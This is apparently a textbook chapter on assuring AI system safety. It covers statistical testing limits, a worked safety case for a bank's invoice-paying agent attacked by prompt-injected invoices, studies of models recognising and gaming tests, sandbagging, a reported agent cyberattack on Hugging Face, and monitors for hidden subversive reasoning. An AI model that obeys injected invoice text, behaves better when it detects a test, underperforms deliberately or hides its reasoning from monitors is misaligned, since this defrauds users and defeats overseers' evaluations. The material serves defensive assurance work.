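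*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

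That is the minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the system does no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020), a consultant's analysis, disputes the larger estimates. It finds that millions of miles are enough in the United States and China, but that Sweden would need 1.9 billion, because its roads are already so safe and a safer benchmark takes more miles to match.

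The invoice agent is easier to test because hostile invoices arrive slowly. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years is for a system that receives ten inputs a second and that nobody can test faster than it runs. If the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to 16 days. The bank receives a hostile invoice about every nine hours. If a test took ten seconds, its testers could get through three years' worth of hostile invoices in a little over eight hours.

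In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later look back at their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt may now be whether the test equipment and the method of judging results are trustworthy. If the bank's checking script notices only half of all unauthorised payments, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a failure rate of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. They also reject the fixed limits on what can be shown that other writers attribute to them, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

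### Trials that resemble real attacks

The bound assumes independent trials, but the trials in large test sets often aren't independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 hostile invoices and produced 100 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the agent's response depends only on the underlying wording, the bank has run 30 independent trials, not 3,000. With no failures in 30 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10.

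*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the assumption that trials are independent. In its model, the chance of failure immediately after a failure can differ from the usual chance, and the assessor states how confident they are that the trials depend on one another. This is more honest than assuming independence by default, but it gives the assessor one more judgement to justify.

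The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers don't know how to convert a program's results from one environment to another, so the bank's bound applies only to hostile invoices drawn from the same mix as those in the test.

Fraudsters change the mix of invoices the agent receives. A certain wording might fool the agent half the time but appear in only one in 10,000 of the invoices the testers' methods produce. The agent would then fail on it only once in 20,000 trials, and the testers would have about a 74% chance of never trying it. Once fraudsters discovered the wording and used it in all 1,000 hostile invoices, the bank would make about 500 unauthorised payments a year, even though the test result would still be correct for the invoices in the test.

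### Models that recognise a test

Another difference between tests and real use, specific to AI, is that a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. It may also behave worse, because it treats actions in a simulation as harmless.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from safety and capability tests and 333 from real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the likely motive was to get a task done or to measure the model. A question that works well on one model can work badly on another, so they used a fifth of the data to choose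 up to five questions for each model.

Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The newest models in the study were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so current models may well be better at recognizing tests.

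Small differences between the scores mean little. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed came from which model had written them, when ideally none should. A more important limitation is that they asked the models directly whether transcripts came from tests. A model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question while it works, and a model could also answer dishonestly to hide the ability.

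Developers also look for models that mention a test in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. But a model's not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the internal activity of six open-weight models. Using 16 pairs of prompts, they found a pattern of activity that distinguished prompts announcing a real user from those announcing an AI evaluator. In every model, this pattern also separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty test, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer.

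Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that the model had noticed it was being tested. The strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. Chat messages and test questions also differ in style, so the pattern may partly reflect style rather than recognition of a test.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites two studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got higher safety scores. But a blatantly harmful request could cause both the suspicion and the refusal, so these studies don't show that suspicion leads to refusal. Abdelnabi and Salem provide better evidence. They altered models' internal signals for test awareness and found that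 the models' compliance with harmful requests changed.

By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little change in behaviour when reasoning models stated that they were in a test. It also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The experiment shows that such a model is possible and that researchers with access to its internals can sometimes correct for the problem, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

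Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

Suppose the bank's agent recognises 80% of the test invoices, perhaps because they come from "Test Supplier Ltd", and never obeys the hostile text in those. Only the other 600 trials are informative, so 3,000 clean trials support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 200 on invoices that the agent takes to be real. At that rate the bank would make five unauthorised payments a year. The testers can reduce the problem by inserting hostile text into copies of genuine invoices. They can also report how recognisable the tests were alongside the results, as Li and colleagues advise.

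### Combining tests with other evidence

So far the bank has treated the agent as a sealed box. In practice it also knows how its engineers designed the agent, and Bayes' theorem shows how to combine this knowledge with the tests. Let $\theta$ be the probability, before testing, that the agent never fails on a hostile invoice. Otherwise it is flawed and fails with probability $p$ each time. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that it is flawed is

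$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

If evidence about the design gives $\theta = 0.9$ and a flawed agent fails once in 1,000 trials, then 3,000 clean trials reduce the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 0.55%. If the design evidence is weak and gives $\theta = 0.5$, the same trials reduce it from 50% to about 4.7%. A bank with this weaker evidence would need about 2,200 more clean trials to reach 0.55%.

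The result also depends on how often a flawed agent fails:

| Failure rate if flawed | Expected unauthorised payments a year if flawed | Chance of passing 3,000 trials | Remaining chance of a flaw, from 10% | Remaining chance of a flaw, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.55% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 74% | 7.6% | 43% |
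| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 97% | 9.7% | 49% |

The same test is less likely to catch rarer failures, because an agent that rarely fails will usually pass. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the trials provide the bank with almost no evidence about whether the flaw exists. The bank can accept this because a flaw that rare would lose it one payment a century. An airline or a chemical plant could not accept the same uncertainty if the failure might kill hundreds of people.

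The bank doesn't know how often a flawed agent would fail, and a convenient guess could make the result far too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the guess. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for automated cars, the assessor states only a partial belief, for example a 90% probability that the failure rate is at or below some design goal $\varepsilon$. Many sets of detailed beliefs fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim and reports that confidence.

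For a claim that the failure rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is higher than $\varepsilon$, the worst case after $n$ clean trials is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Here $\theta$ is the prior probability that the agent meets the goal. The formula assumes that a good agent only just meets it and that a bad agent only just exceeds the limit, since a worse one would probably have failed during the tests. With a goal of 1 in 100,000 and $\theta = 0.9$, the bank can be at least 99.4% confident that its agent fails on no more than 1 hostile invoice in 1,000. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the figure is only 92.2%, about two percentage points higher than before the 3,000 trials.

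The method removes one source of false optimism, but the bank still has to justify $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to be free of safety faults, and then lowering it to allow for doubts about the data. They think this is most promising for simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, which would include the server that checks account numbers but not the language model.

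Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how much experience a high $\theta$ requires. If a development method has succeeded in all of $m$ past projects, and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(m+1)/(m+2)$. With no past projects, this gives the 0.5 in the example above. Reaching 0.9 takes eight successes out of eight. The bank would need eight similar earlier agents and a way to know that none had a flaw, which would itself take a lot of testing. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

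Following a standard doesn't establish how reliable a system is either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" in 2011 that users of the standard still disagreed about how reliable a system must be if its makers had followed the recommended practices.

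Good prior evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high initial confidence in an automated car could reduce the required road testing to a feasible amount. If the prior evidence is weak, a developer can limit how much depends on it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys cars in stages and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next stage.

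The bank could give its agent a tenth of the post for the first year, or about 100 hostile invoices. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent that had passed 3,000 trials without a failure would have a 97% chance of getting through that year without an unauthorised payment, compared with 75% if it handled all the post. A year without a failure would also be better evidence than another 100 invoices from the testers, because the hostile invoices would come from real fraudsters, as long as the bank checked every payment closely enough to notice a failure.

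## Safety cases and the argument from evidence to a safety claim

The bank now has a proof about its payment server, 3,000 test invoices without a failure, and its supplier's published figures on prompt injection. Its directors still need someone to explain whether this evidence shows that the agent is safe enough to pay invoices. A safety case is a reasoned argument from the evidence to the conclusion that a particular system is safe enough for its intended use and setting. Usually the developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to deploy the system.

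According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case is distinctive because it argues for an outcome. A test report might state that the agent made no unauthorised payment in 3,000 trials without explaining whether the trials resembled real fraud. A system card presents a developer's results for a model, but the developer doesn't know what permissions the bank will give it. A compliance checklist records that people followed the required steps, as Birch did before selling an agent that obeyed 1 hostile invoice in 20. All of these can be evidence in a safety case, but its author must also explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Until the author does so convincingly, the reader should assume that the system is unsafe.

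The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Regulators began to set goals and let operators show how they would meet them, because operators knew their plants best and detailed rules could fall behind the technology. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s. Buhl and colleagues note that outsiders can check compliance with a public rule fairly easily, but assessing a long technical case depends on the reviewer's judgement, and a poor case may pass. They still think safety cases could suit frontier AI, since nobody knows which rules would make it safe and developers understand their models better than regulators do.

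### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

The top claim is the conclusion that the author wants the reader to accept. It depends on narrower sub-claims, and evidence supports the narrowest of them. In the argument, the author explains why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them, or why a piece of evidence establishes a sub-claim. The context is the conditions under which the case applies, such as the model's version and permissions. An assumption is something the author accepts without proof, for example that the bank receives about 1,000 hostile invoices a year. If an assumption is wrong, the reader can trace which claims depended on it.

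Authors often draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, a line of argument is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a piece of evidence is a "solution" in a circle. Other symbols attach context, assumptions and justifications to the goals they affect, and a hollow diamond marks a goal that still needs support. Habli and colleagues also use black squares, each linking a step in the safety argument to a separate argument about how much confidence that step deserves.

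Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a simpler notation with the three elements in its name. An argument should link each claim to whatever supports it, so a missing argument is easy to spot. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found such a gap in a published example for a frontier model. The example linked the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly to evidence, with no argument that the evidence was enough.

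Using either notation does not make a weak safety case strong. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was unsure how much structure AI safety cases should have, and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments.

### A case for the invoice agent

The top claim is that the bank can let this version of the agent pay invoices, with its current permissions, and expect at most one unauthorised payment a year. Suppose 900 of the bank's 1,000 hostile invoices come from outsiders who want money sent to a new account. The other 100 come from dishonest suppliers already on the approved list, who want the agent to pay for goods that never arrived. When an invoice names an unlisted account, one clerk compares it with the supplier's earlier letters and a second clerk phones the supplier.

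| Sub-claim | Evidence | Unauthorised payments a year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only accounts on the approved list | Proof about the payment server's code; record of the agent's permissions | 0 |
| Staff wrongly add an account for at most 1 in 2,500 hostile requests | 150 forged requests put to each clerk, with no mistakes | 0.36 |
| The agent obeys at most 1 in 1,000 hostile invoices from listed suppliers | 3,000 test invoices, with no failures | 0.10 |
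| The bank notices when conditions change and can stop the agent | Monthly count of detected attacks; a rehearsed shutdown | – |

The argument connecting the sub-claims is that money can leave only through the server, so a fraudulent payment must go either to an account that staff wrongly added or to one already on the list. Each staff check missed nothing in 150 trials, which supports a miss rate of at most about 1 in 50. At that rate, two checks in a row would let through 1 forgery in 2,500. Together the two routes give at most 0.46 unauthorised payments a year, less than half of what the bank tolerates.

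A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent recognised 80% of the test invoices as tests. This finding weakens the bank's limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, which raises the figure for listed suppliers from 0.10 to 0.50 and the total to 0.86. The top claim still holds, but with a much smaller margin.

Another reviewer notices that the second clerk phones the number printed on the invoice. A fraudster who forges a good invoice will print their own number on it and answer the call, so the second check adds nothing, and the bank could make as many as 18 unauthorised payments a year. The bank can't fix this by rewriting the case. The clerk has to call a number from the bank's own records or a public company register, and the bank has to repeat the test with 150 forgeries good enough to fool the first clerk. If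 the second clerk stops them all, the bank can claim 1 in 2,500 again.

The estimate of 1,000 hostile invoices is still an assumption. At 0.86 unauthorised payments per 1,000 hostile invoices, the bank would exceed its tolerance if it received more than about 1,160 of them a year. Its monthly count of attacks is therefore part of the case, and the bank should decide in advance at what count it will reopen the argument.

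### The BIG argument

Much of the invoice agent's safety case concerns a server and two clerks, and very little concerns the language model's general character. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, recommend reasoning about the whole system in this way. They call their template the BIG argument, which stands for balanced (weighing safety against other values), integrated (connecting the technical evidence to the social setting) and grounded (following established safety practice).

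The top-level argument is an ethical one, that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among those affected. It is supported by an argument about the whole system, which covers hazards, monitoring and human oversight within and outside the intended operating conditions. The level below contains arguments about the system's AI models, with separate templates for a model trained for one purpose and for a general-purpose model. The two templates can be linked, because developers often adapt a general-purpose model to a narrow job.

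One example is a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. If the network misses a fire, the emergency services arrive late, and if it reports one that doesn't exist, they send crews to the wrong place. Engineers turned these hazards into requirements. The system must detect 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, place each within 200 metres of its true position, and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. Testers then know which figures matter and what harm each is meant to prevent.

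The ethical argument would add to the bank's case too. The approved-account list protects the bank by making suppliers who have changed banks wait longer for their money. A small supplier might bear that delay and get little in return, and a board that counted only fraudulent payments would not consider this burden.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

The developer of a frontier model can't describe the setting that precisely. Researchers have therefore proposed arguments about what the model can do, what the safeguards would stop, and what the model would do if nothing stopped it.

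In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Experts set "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and then tests and outside red-teamers provide evidence that the model is below them. The case also includes a margin for the improvement that users could get from a year of better tools and prompts. Once improvements have used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

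This example is only an illustration, and its weakest step is the assumption that the experts put the red lines in the right place. Tests can show that a model fails at certain laboratory tasks, but no test could measure a chance of 1 in 10 million, so that number depends entirely on the assumption.

The argument also fails if the model crosses a red line or deliberately underperforms in the tests. In 2024 AISI thought arguments from capability tests were enough for severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, from the models of the time. Capabilities have grown considerably since then. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a developer could hardly argue now that such agents are incapable of a serious cyberattack.

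A developer in that position can argue that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes this argument necessary for any model that reaches its "High" capability level, because before deployment such a model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how a developer might make a safety case with numbers. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses a model of how many people would misuse the assistant if it took that much effort to calculate the remaining risk. As an invented example, suppose 50 people a year would succeed in misusing an unguarded assistant. If the safeguards take 100 hours to defeat and only one in ten of those people would persist that long, the number falls to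 5. If somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the effort drops to minutes and the number returns to 50. The developer in the paper therefore keeps measuring the effort required after release, so it can respond when its safeguards weaken.

This improves on reporting an attack success rate because it connects the test to the harm. The one-in-ten figure is hard to support with evidence, because red-teamers can measure how long their own attacks take but can't easily learn how persistent a would-be terrorist is. The argument also depends on the developer keeping control of the model, since a thief who copied it could remove the safeguards.

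Safeguards can also guard against a model that tries to act against its developer. AISI suggests testing them with a red team that tries to break them. It adds that a failed attempt counts as evidence only if there is a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the team was skilled enough and motivated to succeed. The developer must also specify what the team was allowed to do, such as whether it could repeatedly jailbreak the model.

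The last resort is to argue that the model is trustworthy: it could cause serious harm but wouldn't. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an assessment of this kind that began in November 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is examining four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
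- Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another. A clean record in internal use means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt, so the third claim depends on the fourth. The second claim is weak if the models can recognise tests, as many now can. A trustworthiness argument fails when a model can both recognise tests and hide its reasoning, and more capable models will probably be better at both.

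Nobody has published a convincing full case of this type. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments and says a complete case could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, the case would end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, which none of Apollo's four claims could provide by itself.

### What companies offer as proof that their safeguards suffice

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a company-wide policy for managing severe risks. A framework might state that the company will add safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case must also show that a particular model complies with the framework and that compliance makes the risk acceptable.

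Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks on what they commit companies to in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), with 50% for a moderately detailed commitment that leaves important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, two others reviewed the results, and the team averaged the scores, weighted by importance, with the four areas below counting equally.

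| Area | Best company | Median | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came a close second overall with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%), and Cohere was last with 8%. The final column shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

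The most serious gap for a safety case is in defining how much risk a company will accept, where every company scored below 25%. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Without a stated tolerance, the evidence has no definite claim to support. Stelling and colleagues want each company to pair a measure of danger with a measure of how well its safeguards work, and to explain why safeguards that reach the set level keep the risk below its tolerance. The companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check in the meantime. For the risk of losing control of a model, they mostly describe open research.

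The team assessed only the companies' frameworks, so low scores don't show that their models are unsafe. A company with excellent unpublished practices would score badly, while one could score well and still break its promises. The scores also reflect whether a commitment exists and how detailed it is, so a company could get credit for a threshold set far too high. The team comes from SaferAI, which helped write G42's third-placed framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the team scored. The lack of stated tolerances is more persuasive than the exact percentages, because anyone can confirm it by reading the frameworks.

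### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls safety cases its "aspirational north star" for that documentation, but accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

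The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's technical advice. To contain a model, developers should strengthen the closed environments in which it trains and the computers that host them, and have versions of the model attack those defences so that developers can find and close the gaps. For monitoring, the company recommends live systems that catch as many harmful actions as possible, alert a person on call, and can pause the training run before harm occurs. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what the models did.

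According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review the safety argument and that each be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the argument in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should stop automatically.

These precautions are sensible, but a list of them is closer to a checklist than to a safety case, which would also have to argue that a run with all of them in place is safe enough and state how safe that is. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers the list far better than current practice but worries that it relies on enumerating risks, since the fatal one may be missing. He doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

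The guidelines cover only training, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has already introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access, because it concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it shouldn't rely on closed environments alone. OpenAI says these requirements have slowed its releases, which suggests they constrain the company to some extent, but outsiders can't judge the safety arguments without seeing them.

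### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection to safety cases in 2011 and argued that engineers should look for ways a system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the case as paperwork. They missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only confirm what the people who wrote them already believe.

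Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar worry about frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Doing so would remove the pressure to defend a conclusion, but the board would still have to work out what the evidence implied, and an unwritten argument is harder to criticise. The mistake about the clerk's phone call was found because the bank had written down that the two checks were independent.

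The main remedy is to state defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, explicitly. Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes them part of the case. Authors and reviewers record each doubt, investigate it, and then change the system, change the argument or explain why the doubt doesn't matter. They must also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. A record that all the bank's clerks had completed fraud training would fail this test, because a bank with careless clerks could produce the same record. The method aims for a case in which nobody can raise a further doubt that would change the decision.

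Listing defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, helps only if someone tries hard to find them. An author can list three weak defeaters, answer them easily and look rigorous. The case therefore needs reviewers who gain nothing from approval. OpenAI has taken a step towards this by using outside assessors alongside its safety cases. OpenAI's guidelines also call for pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and work out why.

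### Numbers for confidence in an argument

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, at NASA, reviewed proposed methods for calculating the probability of a safety case's top-level claim from probabilities assigned to the claims that support it. They found little evidence that any of these methods gave trustworthy results, and showed that the methods could give implausible ones.

If an author estimates confidence in a safety case by multiplying the probabilities of its sub-claims, the result can depend on how finely the argument is divided. With five sub-claims, each given a 95% chance of being true, the case comes out at 77%. If the author splits each sub-claim in two and again gives each one 95%, the figure falls to 60%, although nothing about the system has changed. An author who wanted a higher figure could merge the sub-claims again.

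Some of the bank's numbers have a firmer basis. Each of its three sets of trials has at most a 5% chance of producing a limit that is too low, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most 15%. But this covers only bad luck in the trials, not the chance that the clerk phones the fraudster or that the agent has a second way to pay. Bloomfield and Rushby respond by first judging whether the reasoning is sound and complete, and only then using probabilities. This prevents a high number from hiding a flawed step, but it leaves the board with no overall figure for its confidence.

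### Whether frontier safety cases borrow only the name

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have taken the term "safety case" from safety engineering without most of the practice behind it. Researchers justify safety cases for frontier AI by pointing out that aviation and nuclear power use them. That precedent doesn't support an AI safety case that leaves out the methods those industries use.

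They think the main omission is safety work throughout a system's life. Engineers in other industries start a safety case early in development, identify hazards, and change the design to reduce them. Frontier AI developers often start theirs when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the evidence. Similarly, the strongest part of the bank's case is the design decision to let the agent pay only approved accounts.

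A frontier developer could answer that it has to rely more on tests after training, because a model's behaviour is harder to predict from its design than an engine's. But that doesn't excuse ignoring the earlier stages, because the developer can still choose what to leave out of the training data, which behaviour to reward, and whether the model has access to the internet. OpenAI's guidelines deal with several of these choices, so the criticism applies less to them than to the 2024 cases that prompted it.

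The record in other industries is also weak evidence for or against safety cases. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that industries adopted them because they seemed reasonable, without conclusive evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but practitioners' judgement can be wrong, as it was in the Nimrod's safety case. Accidents are also so rare in these industries that it would be very hard to measure how many a safety case had prevented.

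## Audits, certificates and the independence of assessors

A safety case needs reviewers who gain nothing from approving it, but the bank's own staff may be keen to deploy the agent. An outside assessor could help, but assessors differ in what they examine, who pays them and what they are free to publish. The bank has to check all three before relying on a report or certificate.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

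An evaluation measures something about a system, as when a laboratory sends the invoice agent 3,000 hostile invoices and counts the unauthorised payments. An audit systematically examines evidence against stated criteria. An auditor might check whether those 3,000 trials support the claim that the agent meets the bank's limit of 1 in 1,000, whether the testers left out any failures, and whether they tested the version that the bank will run. In certification, a third party formally confirms that requirements are met, as with Alder's and Birch's certificates. Accreditation formally recognises that a certifier or test laboratory is competent and impartial.

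People often call an evaluation an audit. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had early access to GPT-4 and Claude, but *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* says that METR audited neither model. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, so it had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect deployment, and METR lacked the access it needed even for a proper evaluation. Outside testing has grown since then. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams that tested GPT-5 for capabilities including deception, scheming and offensive cyber skills. Each team used its own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular capability, so these tests were evaluations rather than audits.

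Assessments also differ in who does them. In a first-party assessment, the supplier examines its own product, as Birch did when it rated prompt injection as a low risk. In a second-party assessment, a customer examines it. If the bank attacked Birch's agent before buying it, the bank would have a strong motive to find failures but would see little of how Birch had built the agent. A third-party assessor is independent of both. It may see more than the customer can, but the supplier usually chooses it and pays its fee.

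### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Under that standard, a certifier may not sell advice on management systems, and if it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client. It must audit a client in two stages before issuing a first certificate, return at least once a year, and repeat the full assessment every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they spend on an audit. A national accreditation body can check the certifier against both standards.

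These rules make it less likely that an ignorant or compromised auditor approved Birch. They don't change what the auditor examined, which was Birch's management system, and they still allow Birch to choose and pay the certifier.

A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products under an EU law. For most high-risk uses on the AI Act's own list, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. The main exception is biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance. Providers of biometric systems may do their own assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission has issued as a substitute. If neither exists when the duties begin in December 2027, every such provider will need a notified body.

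The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's evidence doesn't satisfy it. A certificate for a system on the Act's list lasts at most four years. The body must be independent of the provider and must normally carry liability insurance. The member state can withdraw the body's designation if it does poor work.

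Accreditation alone does not make a company a designated assessor under the AI Act. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the testing company DEKRA to assess three categories of biometric AI, but DEKRA has not announced that any state has designated it.

### What the bank could learn from four certificates

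The same article describes three assessment schemes launched on 14 October 2026 by the British Standards Institution (BSI), which also writes standards. BSI already certified companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so a supplier can now go to it for four quite different services.

| BSI service | What BSI examines | What the bank would learn about an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How the supplier manages AI | The supplier sets risk criteria, keeps records and audits itself |
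| AI Risk Management Assessment | How well the supplier identifies and controls the risks of one product | Whether the supplier considered prompt injection in this agent, and what it did about it |
| AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models | How well a finished application works | How accurately the agent reads and summarises invoices |
| Conformity assessment for high-risk biometric AI | Compliance with the AI Act | Nothing, because the agent doesn't use biometrics |

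The performance assessment looks closest to what the bank needs, because BSI tests the finished application with the application's own data, instructions and safeguards. But the five measures Biometric Update lists (correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries) do not include how often the agent obeys a fraudster. Birch's agent could do well on all five and still make 50 unauthorised payments a year at the bank.

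The risk management assessment might expose Birch's mistake. It draws on NIST's framework and on ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance standard for AI risk management. A successful supplier receives a certificate, a technical report and BSI's "Mark of Trust". The bank should ask for the report because it may set out Birch's reasoning about prompt injection, which the mark alone would not show.

The biometric service is still a pilot because no state has designated BSI as a notified body under the Act. For now it helps suppliers prepare for the formal assessment but can't replace it.

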